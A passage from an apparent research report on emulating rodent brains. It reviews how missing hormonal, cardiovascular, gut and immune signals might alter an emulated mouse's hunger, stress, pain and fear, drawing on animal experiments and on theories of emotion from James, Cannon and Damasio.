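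These mice are fat, but in many ways they behave as if they were starving. They eat far more than normal mice and use less energy at rest. When experimenters fed them only as much as their lean littermates ate, they stayed heavier and fatter. They become too cold in rooms where a normal mouse keeps warm by producing extra heat. According to *An unexpected role for the brain in the pathogenesis of diabetic ketoacidosis*, the brain responds to low leptin as it would to depleted fuel stores, whatever the actual stores are. People who inherit leptin deficiency also have an unrelenting drive to eat.

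Leptin injections make *ob/ob* mice eat less, use more energy and lose weight. *Inflammation, a Link between Obesity and Cardiovascular Disease* reports that injections into the brain work at much lower doses than injections into the body. So the missing leptin signal to the brain probably explains most of the mice's behaviour.

An *ob/ob* mouse has lacked leptin all its life, whereas an emulated brain would be copied from a normal adult and lose the hormone at once. Fasting in a normal mouse is a closer precedent. Leptin falls over hours, as *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty* describes, and the fall triggers hunger and reduces energy use. Giving a fasting animal leptin weakens its hormonal response to starvation, so the fall in leptin must cause part of that response.

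The comparison with starvation is only approximate. *Glutamate and GABA in Appetite Regulation* reports that activity in the hypothalamus differed between *ob/ob* mice and fasting mice, with more signalling by the transmitter glutamate in the *ob/ob* mice. Other missing signals could also counteract the effect of missing leptin. *Growth hormone regulates neuroendocrine responses to weight loss via AgRP neurons* identifies growth hormone as another cue for energy shortage. An emulation would then receive no leptin, as if in famine, and no growth hormone, as if food were plentiful. A healthy mouse would never receive this combination, so it is hard to predict how hungry the emulated one would be.

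### Animals without adrenal glands

Corticosterone normally restrains the CRH neurons that start its release. When researchers remove a rat's adrenal glands, these neurons produce more CRH messenger RNA, and replacing the corticosterone lowers the amount again. If CRH activity also rose in an emulation without corticosterone, an observer who used it as a sign of distress would see distress all the time.

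*Gene Regulation System of Vasopressin and Corticotropin-Releasing Hormone*, which reviews these experiments, also reports that rats without adrenal glands had less CRH messenger RNA after a stressful event than rats with them. Some corticosterone seems necessary for a normal response. An emulation without any might have CRH neurons that are overactive at rest but respond weakly when something frightens the mouse.

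Messenger RNA levels indicate how much peptide a cell is preparing to make, which may not match how often the cell fires. A model without gene activity could not reproduce this rise, but it might still reproduce part of the effect, because corticosterone also acts on CRH neurons through faster mechanisms.

More CRH does not necessarily make an animal more fearful. *Differential MR/GR Activation in Mice Results in Emotional States* compares three groups of mice without adrenal glands, given no corticosterone, a low replacement dose or a high one. The researchers expected CRH to be poorly restrained in the first two groups, yet both showed little anxiety, while the mice on the high dose were very anxious.

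Removing the adrenal glands complicates this result because it also removes the main source of adrenaline, which may affect anxiety. The mice without hormone replacement may also have had a little corticosterone left, since the researchers describe them as having activity mainly at the corticosterone receptors that respond to low concentrations.

### Rats without pressure signals

The pressure sensors in the aorta and the carotid arteries fire more as blood pressure rises, which makes the medulla reduce sympathetic activity and slow the heart. If the sensors stop firing, the medulla increases sympathetic activity and speeds up the heart. Cutting their nerves in a healthy rat therefore makes the brain respond as if blood pressure were very low.

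Irigoyen and Krieger (1998), in *Baroreflex control of sympathetic activity in experimental hypertension*, review their laboratory's recordings from the sympathetic nerve to the kidney in awake rats. The nerve's activity was 100% above normal within six hours of the operation and 30% above normal after a day. By day 20 the average was normal, but more heartbeats than usual passed without any activity in the nerve, and the rats' responses to changes in pressure remained 62% to 72% weaker than normal.

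Radaelli, Mancia and colleagues followed the effects for much longer in *Patterns of cardiovascular variability after long-term sino-aortic denervation in unanesthetized adult rats* (2019). They compared 33 normal rats with 10 whose pressure-sensing nerves they had cut, and recorded every heartbeat.

| | Normal rats | 1 day after cutting | 3 days | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 95 | 95 | 103 | 87 |
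| Variance of blood pressure (mmHg²) | 12 | 59 | 61 | 64 |
| Mean interval between beats (ms) | 171 | 145 | 160 | 182 |
| Variance of that interval (ms²) | 24 | 8 | 17 | 71 |

Mean pressure rose only briefly, but its variability stayed high, with the standard deviation rising from about 3.4 mmHg to about 8. The normal rats were several months younger than those in the seven-month recordings, though Radaelli and colleagues cite evidence that age has little effect on these measures.

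The heart rate figures matter more for detecting pain. A day after the operation, the rats' hearts beat faster and more evenly, as those of Arras and colleagues' mice did after surgery without painkillers. The operation may have been painful, but losing pressure signals would be expected to speed up the heart even without pain. An emulation without these signals could therefore send out commands like those of an animal in pain before anything painful was done to it. If the sympathetic command was already close to its maximum, real pain might add little to it.

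Rats do not always adapt fully to losing these nerves. *Activity-Dependent Neuroplastic Changes in Autonomic Circuitry Modulating Cardiovascular Control* reports an eight-week experiment in which inactive rats without the nerves had a mean blood pressure of 131 mmHg, compared with 122 mmHg in inactive rats with them.

An emulation has no blood pressure to become unstable, so only the change in the brain's commands would carry over. The first few hours after the nerves are cut may be the best guide to that change, because a run may simulate far less than 20 days, and a model whose connections cannot change with experience might not adapt even in a longer run.

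The living brain also has a backup way to detect low blood pressure. In *On the regulation of arterial blood pressure by an intracranial baroreceptor mechanism*, researchers cut the nerves from the pressure sensors, heart and lungs of anaesthetised rats. When a drug then lowered blood pressure to about 44 mmHg, activity in the kidney nerve still rose by 38%, compared with 46% in rats with intact nerves. The researchers attribute this to a pressure sensor inside the skull. Irigoyen and Krieger found a much weaker reflex after cutting the nerves, perhaps because their rats were awake or their pressure changes were different. An emulation with no blood vessels would also lack the sensor inside the skull.

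### Four ways to fill a missing channel

Engineers could leave each missing signal at zero or hold it at a constant, normal value. They could also replay a recording from a living animal, or calculate the signal from a running model of the organ that would send it. A replayed signal rises and falls normally, but the emulated brain cannot influence it.

| Input | Leptin | Corticosterone | Arterial pressure |
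|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Resembles starvation | Removes the restraint on CRH neurons | Resembles severe blood loss |
| Constant | Stays normal however little the mouse eats | Has no daily rhythm or hourly pulses | Has no pulse |
| Replay | Follows another animal's meals | Has a normal rhythm but no response to the emulated mouse's stress | Has a normal pulse that ignores the brain's commands |
| Live model | Falls when the mouse stops eating | Rises after CRH neurons fire, then restrains them | Changes with the commanded heart rate and vessel width |

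A constant input is most defensible for leptin, which changes over hours. But it does cut a feedback loop, because the brain helps to set the level of leptin as well as responding to it. *POMC neurons expressing leptin receptors coordinate metabolic responses to fasting* reports that leptin fell sharply in normal mice during a 48-hour fast, but not in mice whose POMC neurons, a group in the hypothalamus that suppresses feeding, lacked leptin receptors. When the researchers removed the receptors in adulthood, these mice lost as much weight and fat as normal mice did.

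Cutting this loop may do little harm in an emulation, which does not use up fat and has no reason to conserve it. A constant leptin level would matter more to an observer who wanted to know how a mouse in pain behaves after refusing food for two days. Replaying recorded leptin would be no better, since the recorded level would follow the meals of a mouse that was eating. Supplying leptin alone may not be enough either. The study of growth hormone suggests that this second signal explains why replacing leptin does not fully reverse the hormonal response to weight loss.

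The constant chosen for corticosterone could affect the emulated animal's mood. The mice on high replacement were much more anxious than those on low. *Dysregulated Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal Axis Function Contributes to Altered Endocrine and Neurobehavioral Responses* reports that four weeks of corticosterone in the drinking water reduced CRH messenger RNA in the hypothalamus but not in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. That experiment had only four animals per group. If both results hold, a constant set too high could make an emulated mouse more anxious while quietening the neurons that an observer was monitoring for distress.

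Replaying recorded corticosterone levels would restore the daily rhythm and the hourly pulses if engineers kept the recording synchronized with the emulated brain's own clock. Otherwise the mouse might receive its evening peak at dawn. Even a well-timed replay would not respond to events. After a fright, the CRH neurons would fire, but the recorded hormone level would lack the rise that normally helps end the stress response.

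Arterial pressure changes within each heartbeat, so a constant signal is a poor substitute. In a living animal, pressure sensors fire in bursts as each pulse passes. Researchers have found increased sympathetic activity in heart failure patients whose pumps push blood continuously. A constant signal might therefore disturb the brain's commands even if it matches the normal average.

The value of the constant would also directly influence those commands. In *Open-loop analysis on sympathetically mediated arterial pressure and urine output responses*, Kawada, Hayama and colleagues (2020) used the reflex from the carotid sensors to raise and lower sympathetic activity over a wide range in ten anaesthetised rats. Engineers who chose a pressure for an emulated mouse would also be choosing part of its sympathetic activity.

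A replayed recording would supply the pulse, but often at the wrong rate. Suppose the recording has 600 beats a minute and the emulated brain sends signals that would slow a real heart to 500. The brain would still receive ten pulses a second instead of about eight. A replay would also leave out the correction that pressure signals normally provide. *The role of arterial baroreceptors in the regulation of arterial pressure*, by McRitchie, Vatner and colleagues, reports that drugs changed blood pressure in conscious dogs two to four times as much after the pressure-sensing nerves were cut. In an emulated mouse without this correction, a sympathetic response to a fright might be stronger or last longer than in a living mouse.

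One advantage of replays is that a researcher could run the same emulation twice with the same recording, once with a simulated injury and once without, and attribute the difference to the injury. But Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) point out in *Whole Brain Emulation* that noise or chaotic dynamics can make emulations diverge, so the researcher might need to repeat the comparison many times.

Whether to hold a signal constant or use a live model depends on how long the emulation runs and how quickly its brain could change the signal. For a run of a few seconds, constant levels of leptin and corticosterone should be enough, but arterial pressure already needs a live model. Over half an hour, corticosterone would need one too, because a living animal's level could rise and peak in that time. Leptin could stay constant until the run was long enough for a missed meal to affect it. Live models also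 carry risks, since an error in a simulated heart would send the brain a false signal.

### A pig's brain with a replayed pulse

Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, came close to testing a replay in living brains. They anaesthetised two pigs and clamped the large arteries so that a pump supplied the head with blood separately from most of the body. Software made the pump repeat a single recorded pressure wave for up to five hours. The first pig received its own recorded wave, and the second received the first pig's wave, scaled up to match the second pig's higher pressure.

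In the second pig, mean pressure in the carotid artery was 67 mmHg before the switch and 66 afterwards. Flow changed more, rising from 6.2 to 9.0 millilitres per beat. Electrodes on the brain's surface and deeper inside recorded almost the same activity as before in every frequency band, apart from some electrical interference in the first pig. The brain tissue looked normal under a microscope.

Shariff and colleagues do not describe cutting any nerves. The pump supplied the part of the circulation that contained the carotid arteries' pressure sensors, so these sensors could have sent the medulla a signal from a replayed pulse that did not respond to the medulla's commands. The experiment therefore suggests that a brain can keep its large-scale rhythms for hours with a replayed pressure signal.

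It is much weaker evidence about pain or distress, because the pigs were under anaesthesia and the electrodes reached regions such as the hippocampus and striatum, not the hypothalamus or medulla. The activity of CRH neurons or the brain's commands to the sympathetic nerves could have changed a great deal without affecting these recordings. Shariff and colleagues could have programmed the pump to deliver a steady flow, but they did not compare steady flow with a pulse, so the results cannot show whether replaying a bodily signal is better than holding it constant.

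The experiment also did not test the effect of having no hormones. The pump circulated the pigs' own blood, topped up with blood from other pigs, and both would have contained hormones. Shariff and colleagues report no hormone measurements. Hormone levels may have drifted because the pumped circuit did not include the liver, which normally breaks down many hormones.

The result does show that separating a brain from the body's circulation does not necessarily stop its electrical activity. Researchers using an earlier system, BrainEx, restored some cell functions in pig brains four hours after death, as *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* describes, but electrical recordings from the surface of those brains stayed flat. The brains had been without oxygen for hours and received an artificial fluid instead of blood. Either could explain the flat recordings,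 even if the missing body played no role.

### Models without hormone receptors

A missing hormone can disturb an emulation only if the model has some way to respond to that hormone. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation. A model with no leptin receptors, for example, has no variable for leptin, so the lack of leptin cannot make any neuron behave as if the mouse were starving.

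This objection is good for hormones but weaker for nerve signals. Blood pressure signals reach the medulla through ordinary synapses, which an accurate wiring map should include. A simple emulation might therefore respond to the absence of these signals as if the mouse were bleeding to death, yet be unaffected by the lack of leptin.

A model without hormone receptors may still contain the effects of hormones. When recordings from living animals are available, modellers adjust the parameters until the simulated neurons fire at the observed rates. The animals had hormones in their blood at the time. As a simplified example, suppose the drive *I* that makes a CRH neuron fire is

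*I* = *b* − *kh*

where *b* is the drive without corticosterone, *h* is the amount of corticosterone and *k* is how strongly the hormone restrains the neuron. If *b* is 10, *k* is 0.05 and *h* is 100, the drive is 10 − 5 = 5. A modeller who ignored corticosterone and fitted one constant to the recordings would get 5. The neuron would then behave normally without any hormone in the model, because the constant already includes the average restraint.

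If the modeller instead measured *b* in brain tissue kept in a dish without corticosterone, the neuron's drive in an emulation without the hormone would be 10, twice the normal value. If the fitted *b* already includes the hormone's restraint, adding corticosterone receptors and a normal hormone level would make the model more realistic but subtract the restraint a second time, reducing the drive from 5 to 0. Engineers who add a hormone to a fitted model therefore need to refit the model.

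The average bodily state hidden in a fitted model may not be that of a comfortable animal. Zanichelli and colleagues note that large-scale recordings usually last only minutes to hours and require researchers to hold the animal's head still. Restraint raises corticosterone and heart rate, especially in mice that are not used to it. A model fitted to such recordings could have the brain activity of a stressed mouse as its resting state, and an observer who took that state as normal would miss the stress.

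## Does feedback from the body change pain and fear in animals?

Missing or false bodily signals could change the commands an emulated brain sends to the heart and glands. They could also change how much pain or fear the emulated animal feels, if it feels anything. Researchers have looked for such effects in living rats and mice by altering one signal, such as the heartbeat or a hormone, and watching how the animals behave.

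Behaviour is only an indirect measure of affective state. In the elevated plus maze, a common test of anxiety, a mouse explores a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. Anxious mice spend less time on the open arms, but tired or less curious mice might too. In fear conditioning, an animal learns that a tone predicts a shock, and experimenters measure how long it freezes when it hears the tone. A place preference test gives more direct evidence of whether an experience is unpleasant, because the animal can leave the place associated with it.

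### Making a mouse's heart race

In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a racing heart can cause anxiety as well as result from it. They used a virus to add a light-sensitive protein to the heart muscle of mice, and fitted each mouse with a vest that carried a small LED. Each flash passed through the skin and triggered a heartbeat. The LED drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second out of every two seconds, and the heart kept its own pace the rest of the time. Control mice wore the same vest but lacked the protein, so the light did not affect their hearts.

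The racing heart did not seem unpleasant in itself. In a box where the LED flashed only on one side, paced mice spent as much time on that side as on the other (16 mice in each group). Pacing didn't change how mice reacted to a hot plate either. But in the plus maze, paced mice spent less time on the open arms than controls did.

A lever task gave a similar result. Thirsty mice, eight in each group, could press a lever 50 times for drops of water. Without shocks, paced mice pressed as readily as controls. When 10% of presses delivered a mild shock instead of water, the paced mice slowed down, and three of the eight did not finish. Control mice slowed down only when the experimenters raised the share to 30%.

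Paced mice also avoided the centre of an open arena, but this evidence is weaker. The test had only nine paced mice and five controls. Hsueh and colleagues report a p-value of 0.024 for whether the two groups changed differently over the session. Their test statistic (*F* = 1.531, with 2 and 24 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.24, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

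The bursts may affect anxiety more than the average heart rate does. If a mouse's natural rate is 600 beats a minute, pacing its heart at 900 for half a second in every two seconds raises the average to 675. When the team instead paced hearts at about 660 beats a minute with irregular timing, the mice behaved like controls. The comparison is rough because the natural rate may have changed between bursts. But it suggests that a constant heart signal, even with the right average, would leave out something that affects anxiety.

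Pacing increased activity in several brain regions, including the posterior insula, an area of cortex that receives signals from the organs. The team then silenced this area in six paced mice. All six finished the lever task despite the shocks, compared with one of six paced mice whose insula still worked normally. The mice with a silenced insula still pressed more slowly than on the day without shocks, so silencing it only partly reversed the effect of pacing. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex, another region that pacing had activated, did not help.

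Silencing the posterior insula did not make mice less anxious when their hearts were not being paced, so ordinary anxiety in these tests doesn't seem to depend on heart signals reaching that region. An emulated mouse without a heart could probably still be anxious, though the lack of heart signals might affect other parts of its brain.

The experimenters knew which mice had the light-sensitive protein, although software tracked the animals' movements in the mazes. The method also could not slow a heart below its natural rate, so it didn't test what happens when heart signals weaken or disappear. The pacing sped up the mice's hearts without any command from their brains, which may be more alarming than a heartbeat that speeds up for an obvious reason. An emulation with replayed heart signals would also sense a heartbeat that its brain had not commanded. If the recording came from a frightened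 animal, it might make the emulated mouse more anxious whenever its virtual surroundings seemed risky.

### A slower heartbeat during freezing

When a mouse freezes in fear, its heart often slows. In *Fear balance is maintained by bodily feedback to the insular cortex*, Klein, Dolensek and colleagues (2021) found that the insula in mice responded more strongly to cues that predicted harm more reliably. The slower heartbeat during freezing then weakened this response. The Max Planck Society, the researchers' own institution, describes this in *Balancing fear* (2021) as a way for the body to keep fear within bounds.

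This fits the pacing results, in which a fast heartbeat increased insula activity and a slow one reduced it. Feedback from the heart can therefore amplify or dampen fear. An emulation of the brain alone would lose both effects.

Klein and colleagues also disturbed the feedback by stimulating the vagus nerve. This upset the balance between keeping a learned fear and extinguishing it (gradually ceasing to fear a cue that no longer leads to harm). Silencing the insula had a similar effect. But Hsueh and colleagues avoided vagus stimulation because it also slows breathing and can reduce anxiety in other ways.

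Stimulating the vagus nerve has consistently helped rats extinguish a learned fear, according to the review *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* (2026). The benefit disappeared when researchers cut the vagus. Stimulation also helped rats that had gone through a procedure that is meant to imitate post-traumatic stress disorder and otherwise makes fear slow to fade. Researchers added the signal in a controlled way during training, so these experiments don't show that ordinary vagal signals have the same effect.

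Total activity in the insula would be a poor measure of an emulated mouse's fear. *Bidirectional fear modulation by discrete anterior insular circuits in male mice* reports that stimulating the connection from the front of the insula to the amygdala increased freezing, while stimulating the connection from the front of the insula to the thalamus reduced it. The insula also affects fear when nobody has altered the heartbeat. *Interoceptive Insular Cortex Mediates Both Innate Fear and Contextual Threat Conditioning* (Rodríguez, Ceric and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which inactivating the interoceptive part of the insula before training impaired rats' memory of a feared sound.

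Breathing seems to prolong fear. In *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, researchers found that the breathing rhythm sets the pace of activity in part of a mouse's prefrontal cortex and helps the mouse stay frozen, but does not help start the freezing. They propose that bodily feedback may generally sustain emotions that the brain has already started. An emulated mouse that received no breathing signals might therefore start freezing at the right moment but stop too soon, and an observer could mistake this for mild fear.

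### Cutting the nerve from the gut

The vagus also carries signals from the gut. In *Gut Vagal Afferents Differentially Modulate Innate Anxiety and Learned Fear*, Klarer, Arnold and colleagues (2014) surgically disconnected all the vagal sensory fibres that run from the abdomen to the brain in rats, while sparing many of the outgoing fibres. The rats became less wary of things that rats avoid by instinct, but once they had learned to fear a sound, they kept freezing to it for longer than normal rats.

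Losing one kind of feedback made the animals bolder in one situation and kept them afraid for longer in another. If the same happened in an emulation, a researcher who only watched the mouse explore a virtual maze would think it unusually calm. The cause of the longer freezing is uncertain. *Ascending Vagal Sensory and Central Noradrenergic Pathways Modulate Retrieval of Passive Avoidance* points out that the rats had lost the fibres before their training began, so they may have learned the fear more strongly or been slower to unlearn it.

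Other experiments support the link between gut signals and anxiety. *Neural Pathway for Gut Feelings* compares fasted rats with rats that had just eaten after a fast. The fed rats entered the centre of an open arena less often and travelled less far there, although both groups covered about the same total distance. The researchers conclude that the vagus adjusts anxiety from meal to meal, perhaps because a hungry animal has to take risks to find food. An emulated mouse whose gut signals stayed at zero, or at the level of a full stomach, would lack this adjustment.

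Gut signals may also cause some of the anxiety that accompanies disease. *Gastric vagal afferent signaling to the basolateral amygdala mediates anxiety-like behaviors* reports that in mice with inflamed colons, cutting vagal branches or destroying about 80% of the gut's vagal sensory fibres reduced anxious behaviour in three tests, but not significantly in a fourth, the open arena. Cutting the nerve worked better than destroying the sensory fibres, possibly because some of those fibres survived or because cutting the nerve also blocked signals from the brain to the gut.

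Cutting the vagus can remove brain activity that an observer might use as a sign of anxiety. In *Stress-induced vagal activity influences anxiety-relevant prefrontal and amygdala neuronal oscillations*, researchers recorded the vagus nerve in male mice exploring a plus maze. When the nerve fired faster, rhythms of 2 to 4 cycles a second weakened in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala, and rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles a second strengthened. Both rhythms normally changed as a mouse moved around the maze, but not after researchers had cut its vagus. If an emulation without vagal input lacked these changes, that would not mean the emulated mouse was calm.

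### Corticosterone and pain from the gut

Corticosterone can increase pain sensitivity by acting on a small part of the brain. Researchers in Oklahoma placed pellets of the hormone on the left and right central amygdala of rats. *Stress-Induced Chronic Visceral Pain of Gastrointestinal Origin*, a review from the group, reports that after seven days the rats behaved more anxiously and reacted more strongly when experimenters stretched their colons from inside. Johnson, Myers and colleagues (2010), in *Brain Activation in Response to Visceral Stimulation in Rats with Amygdala Implants*, used brain imaging to look for the regions involved. The review describes a stronger response to stretching throughout the brain.

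The effect depends on slow changes in gene activity. The pellets altered the gene for one of the hormone's receptors, which led cells in the amygdala to make more CRH. Corticosterone restrains the CRH neurons in the hypothalamus, so an observer monitoring only those neurons would miss this increase. A model without gene activity would not reproduce it.

Part of the rats' sensitivity may have come from the colon. *Stereotaxic Exposure of the Central Nucleus of the Amygdala to Corticosterone* reports an experiment on 32 male rats from a low-anxiety strain, in which corticosterone pellets made the colon wall leakier than cholesterol pellets did. A leaky gut can let irritants reach the nerve endings in its wall, which would then send stronger signals to the brain. An emulated rat without a colon would keep the change in the amygdala but lose this feedback from the colon, so the hormone might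 increase its pain less than it does in a living rat.

These experiments show the effect of too much corticosterone in one place. Researchers can remove the adrenal glands to study the effect of having none, but pain tests are then hard to interpret because corticosterone also restrains inflammation. Without it, an injured paw tends to swell more, and the swelling might cause more pain even if the animal's brain processes pain normally.

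If a rat without adrenal glands is unusually sensitive after an injury, giving it a steady dose of corticosterone helps to show why. If a constant normal level of the hormone restores normal sensitivity, the rat needed only the baseline level. If not, it may have needed the rise that normally follows an injury, or another adrenal hormone such as adrenaline. The same comparison would show whether a constant corticosterone level is good enough for an emulation. The mice without adrenal glands described earlier were calm on little or no corticosterone and anxious on a high dose, which suggests that the level matters, although that experiment measured anxiety rather than pain.

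### Inflammation and the circuit that restrains it

A rodent injected with endotoxin, the kind of bacterial toxin that Lang and colleagues used, soon stops eating, moves little and avoids other animals. It often becomes more sensitive to painful stimuli too. Biologists call these changes sickness behaviour. The animal has no wound and no living bacteria in it, so its immune response to the toxin must trigger them.

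The vagus carries part of that response to the brain. *A body–brain circuit that regulates body inflammatory responses* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research linking the nerve to fever, raised corticosterone, increased pain sensitivity and loss of interest in food and company. The review *Postoperative neurocognitive disorder* (2026) cites evidence that cutting the vagus weakens endotoxin's effects on the brain.

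Jin and colleagues traced the vagal route in mice. After an endotoxin injection, blood cytokines peaked at about two hours, and neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract became active as the immune response developed. Cutting the vagus below the diaphragm removed about 80% of this brain activity. Endotoxin did not activate these neurons in mice lacking a protein that immune cells need to respond to it, so the neurons were reacting to the immune response, not to the toxin itself.

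Of 423 recorded vagal neurons, 21 responded to cytokines that promote inflammation, and a separate group of 11 responded to one that suppresses it. *Neural representation of cytokines by vagal sensory neurons* examines whether individual neurons also produce distinct signals for particular cytokines. If they do, engineers could not imitate an infection simply by making the whole vagus more active.

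The brainstem neurons also act on the immune system. When the team silenced them, the cytokine IL-1β rose to about 800 picograms per millilitre after endotoxin, compared with 200 in control mice. The anti-inflammatory cytokine IL-10 reached only about 250, compared with 750 in the controls. Each group had six mice. Activating the same neurons had the opposite effect. In another experiment, the team gave mice a lethal dose of endotoxin. All the control mice died within four days, but about 90% of the mice with the circuit activated survived.

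More activity in this circuit can harm the animal. Mice infected with *Salmonella* carried far more bacteria when the team kept the circuit strongly active, presumably because they needed the inflammation to fight the infection. Activating the brainstem neurons during exposure to endotoxin had no effect on corticosterone, so measuring the HPA axis would not show what this circuit was doing.

Jin and colleagues measured cytokines, tissue damage and survival, not pain or mood. A living mouse with less inflammation probably feels less ill, but the experiments did not test this. Losing the feedback is dangerous for a living mouse because inflammation runs out of control, but an emulated mouse has no tissue to inflame. If engineers gave it a fixed cytokine signal, however, that signal would continue even if its brain sent the signals that normally reduce inflammation. The mouse might then stay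 in a sick state for as long as the program ran.

### Hunger and lasting pain

*A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain* (Alhadeff, Su and colleagues, 2018) compared well-fed mice with mice that had gone 24 hours without food. The researchers injected a paw with formalin, an irritant that causes pain in two phases. A mouse licks the paw for the first few minutes, while the formalin stimulates nerve endings directly, and again later, as the tissue becomes inflamed. Hunger reduced licking in the later phase but did not change responses to immediate threats such as a plate heated to 52°C.

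The team traced the effect to AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, in the hypothalamus. Stimulating them reduced licking, so the fasted mice probably didn't lick less merely because they were weak. The important connection runs to the parabrachial nucleus, where the neurons release neuropeptide Y. Activating that connection alone worked as well as painkillers. Acute pain from heat, in turn, inhibited the hunger neurons, so it may briefly suppress a mouse's appetite.

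Later experiments confirm that fasting reduces inflammatory pain. In *Antinociceptive effect of intermittent fasting via the orexin pathway*, six hours without food reduced licking in the second phase, and 12 or 24 hours reduced it more. It is less clear whether hunger leaves immediate responses unchanged. In *Characterization of changes of pain behavior and signal transduction system*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2018) starved mice for 12, 24 or 48 hours and found that they were also less sensitive to filaments pressed against the skin and slower to flick their tails away from a harmful stimulus.

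The tail flick is largely a spinal reflex, so if hunger weakens it, hunger may act partly in the spinal cord or the nerves that lead to it. An emulation based on a brain scan would include neither, but it might still reproduce the pathway through the parabrachial nucleus.

A recent meal can reduce pain too. *The analgesic effect of refeeding on acute and chronic inflammatory pain* compared mice that always had food, mice that had fasted for a day, and mice that had fasted and then eaten for two hours, with eight or nine mice in each group. The fasted and refed mice both showed less pain behaviour after formalin than the mice that always had food. Pain therefore does not simply fall as hunger rises, so engineers could not predict its strength from a single hunger setting.

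In 2025 the group that ran the hunger experiments reported recordings from parabrachial neurons that carry Y1, a receptor for neuropeptide Y, according to Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site. These neurons fired steadily during lasting pain, even after outward signs of pain had faded. Hunger, thirst and fear all reduced lasting pain, and the researchers think neuropeptide Y quiets the neurons when another need is more urgent.

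Vitone (2025), in *Nature's Own 'Off Switch' for Chronic Pain*, a University of Pittsburgh article, adds that the team frightened the mice with fox scent. Mice with nerve injuries stopped overreacting to a light touch or a drop of cool liquid. The neurons are scattered among many other cell types in the parabrachial nucleus, so they, like the neurons that slow the heart, would be hard to find from a wiring map alone.

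If an emulated mouse's hypothalamus responded to missing leptin as it would to starvation, its hunger neurons might suppress lasting pain. Engineers would remove this relief if they fixed the mouse's bodily signals at those of a well-fed animal. But keeping the mouse hungry would be a poor way to protect it, because hunger is unpleasant too. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) report in a preprint, *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, that active hunger neurons increase the brain's dopamine response to food and reduce its response to other rewards. A permanently hungry emulation might therefore get little pleasure from a rich virtual environment.

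Illness makes activity in the hunger neurons harder to interpret. *Hypothalamic regulation of sepsis-associated anorexia* (2026), a review, describes conflicting results from mice given endotoxin. In one experiment, a marker of recent activity suggested that the neurons responded less than usual to fasting. In other experiments, direct recordings showed that the neurons could stay active in fasted mice, even though endotoxin suppresses appetite. Active hunger neurons therefore do not always mean that an animal wants to eat.

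### When the feedback is missing

In the experiments, bodily feedback does not consistently make an animal's condition better or worse. The table lists the role each signal seems to play in living rodents and a guess at what an emulated mouse would experience without it.

| Bodily signal | Role in living rodents | Possible result in an emulation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing heart | Amplifies anxiety in risky places | Less anxiety under threat |
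| Slow heart during freezing | Dampens the insula's response to danger | Fear that is less well regulated |
| Breathing rhythm | Prolongs freezing | Shorter freezing |
| Vagal signals from the gut | Increase instinctive wariness and help learned fear to fade | Bolder exploration, but longer-lasting learned fear |
| High corticosterone | Amplifies gut pain and anxiety | Less extra sensitivity after long stress |
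| Cytokines | Start sickness behaviour | No illness, unless engineers supply the signal |
| Hunger signals | Dampen lasting pain | More lasting pain, or less if the brain responds as if starving |

The guesses are most reliable for the gut, because researchers removed its vagal signals. But the rats had time to adapt to the loss and still received gut hormones through the blood. For the heart and corticosterone, the main experiments added an abnormal signal instead of removing the normal one. A racing heart can make an animal more anxious even if losing the heart's signals would not make it calmer than usual.

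Cytokines are the only signals in the table that clearly start a bad state by themselves. The others mostly change the strength or duration of a response the brain can start without them. Rats without vagal signals from the gut still froze at a sound they had learned to fear, and mice whose hearts were racing reacted to a hot plate much as other mice did. This makes it doubtful that an emulated mouse would be free of fear or pain merely because it had no body.

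None of these experiments removed all the signals at once from an awake animal, and the effect of doing so may not equal the sum of the separate effects. Hunger, thirst and fear can each suppress lasting pain through the same parabrachial neurons. An emulated mouse that never became hungry might therefore still feel less pain when frightened, and an observer who saw it stop guarding its paw could not assume that it felt better overall.

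## What do theories of emotion predict, and what do patients show?

A mouse with a racing heart avoids open places, but it can't report whether it feels more afraid. People who have lost some of the feedback from their bodies through injury or disease can describe their feelings. Their reports bear on an old dispute in psychology about whether people would still feel fear or anger without a pounding heart and tense muscles. The competing theories make different predictions about a brain with no body.

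### Four predictions

In 1884 the American psychologist William James argued that the sight of a bear directly makes a person tremble, and that the person feels afraid because of the trembling. Common sense holds that the fear comes first. The review *Understanding Emotions* quotes James's definition of emotion as "our feeling of [bodily] changes as they occur". James thought that if we imagined a strong emotion and took away every sensation of its bodily symptoms, only a cold judgement would remain. His theory therefore predicts that a brain without bodily feedback would recognise danger but feel little or no fear.

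James counted changes in the muscles as well as the organs, so under his theory a brain with virtual limbs could have some emotion. The Danish physician Carl Lange, who published a similar theory in 1885, emphasised the circulation, which virtual limbs don't provide.

Rolls (2025) objects in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that these theories don't explain why people run away from some things and not others. Presumably the brain has to judge an event as bad before the body reacts. An accurate emulation could make the same judgement, so the dispute is over whether the judgement feels like anything when no body responds to it.

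The physiologist Walter Cannon thought that emotion arises within the brain and that bodily changes are only its effects. Cats still showed rage after he removed their sympathetic nerves, and Charles Sherrington had reported in 1900 that dogs still behaved emotionally after he cut their spinal cords. Cannon also argued that the organs respond slowly, and in much the same way in fear as in rage, so their feedback could hardly be what makes one emotion feel different from another. On his view, an emulated brain would have emotions as strong as the original animal's. But his cats couldn't report what they felt, so his experiments show only that emotional behaviour survives, which James could have accepted.

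The neurologist Antonio Damasio agrees with James that feelings are perceptions of the body, but adds that the brain's emotional circuits can directly change its maps of the body's condition, as if the heart had already begun to race. He calls this the "as-if body loop". An emulation with accurate body maps could therefore have feelings, though Damasio doubts that they would match those produced by a real change in the body.

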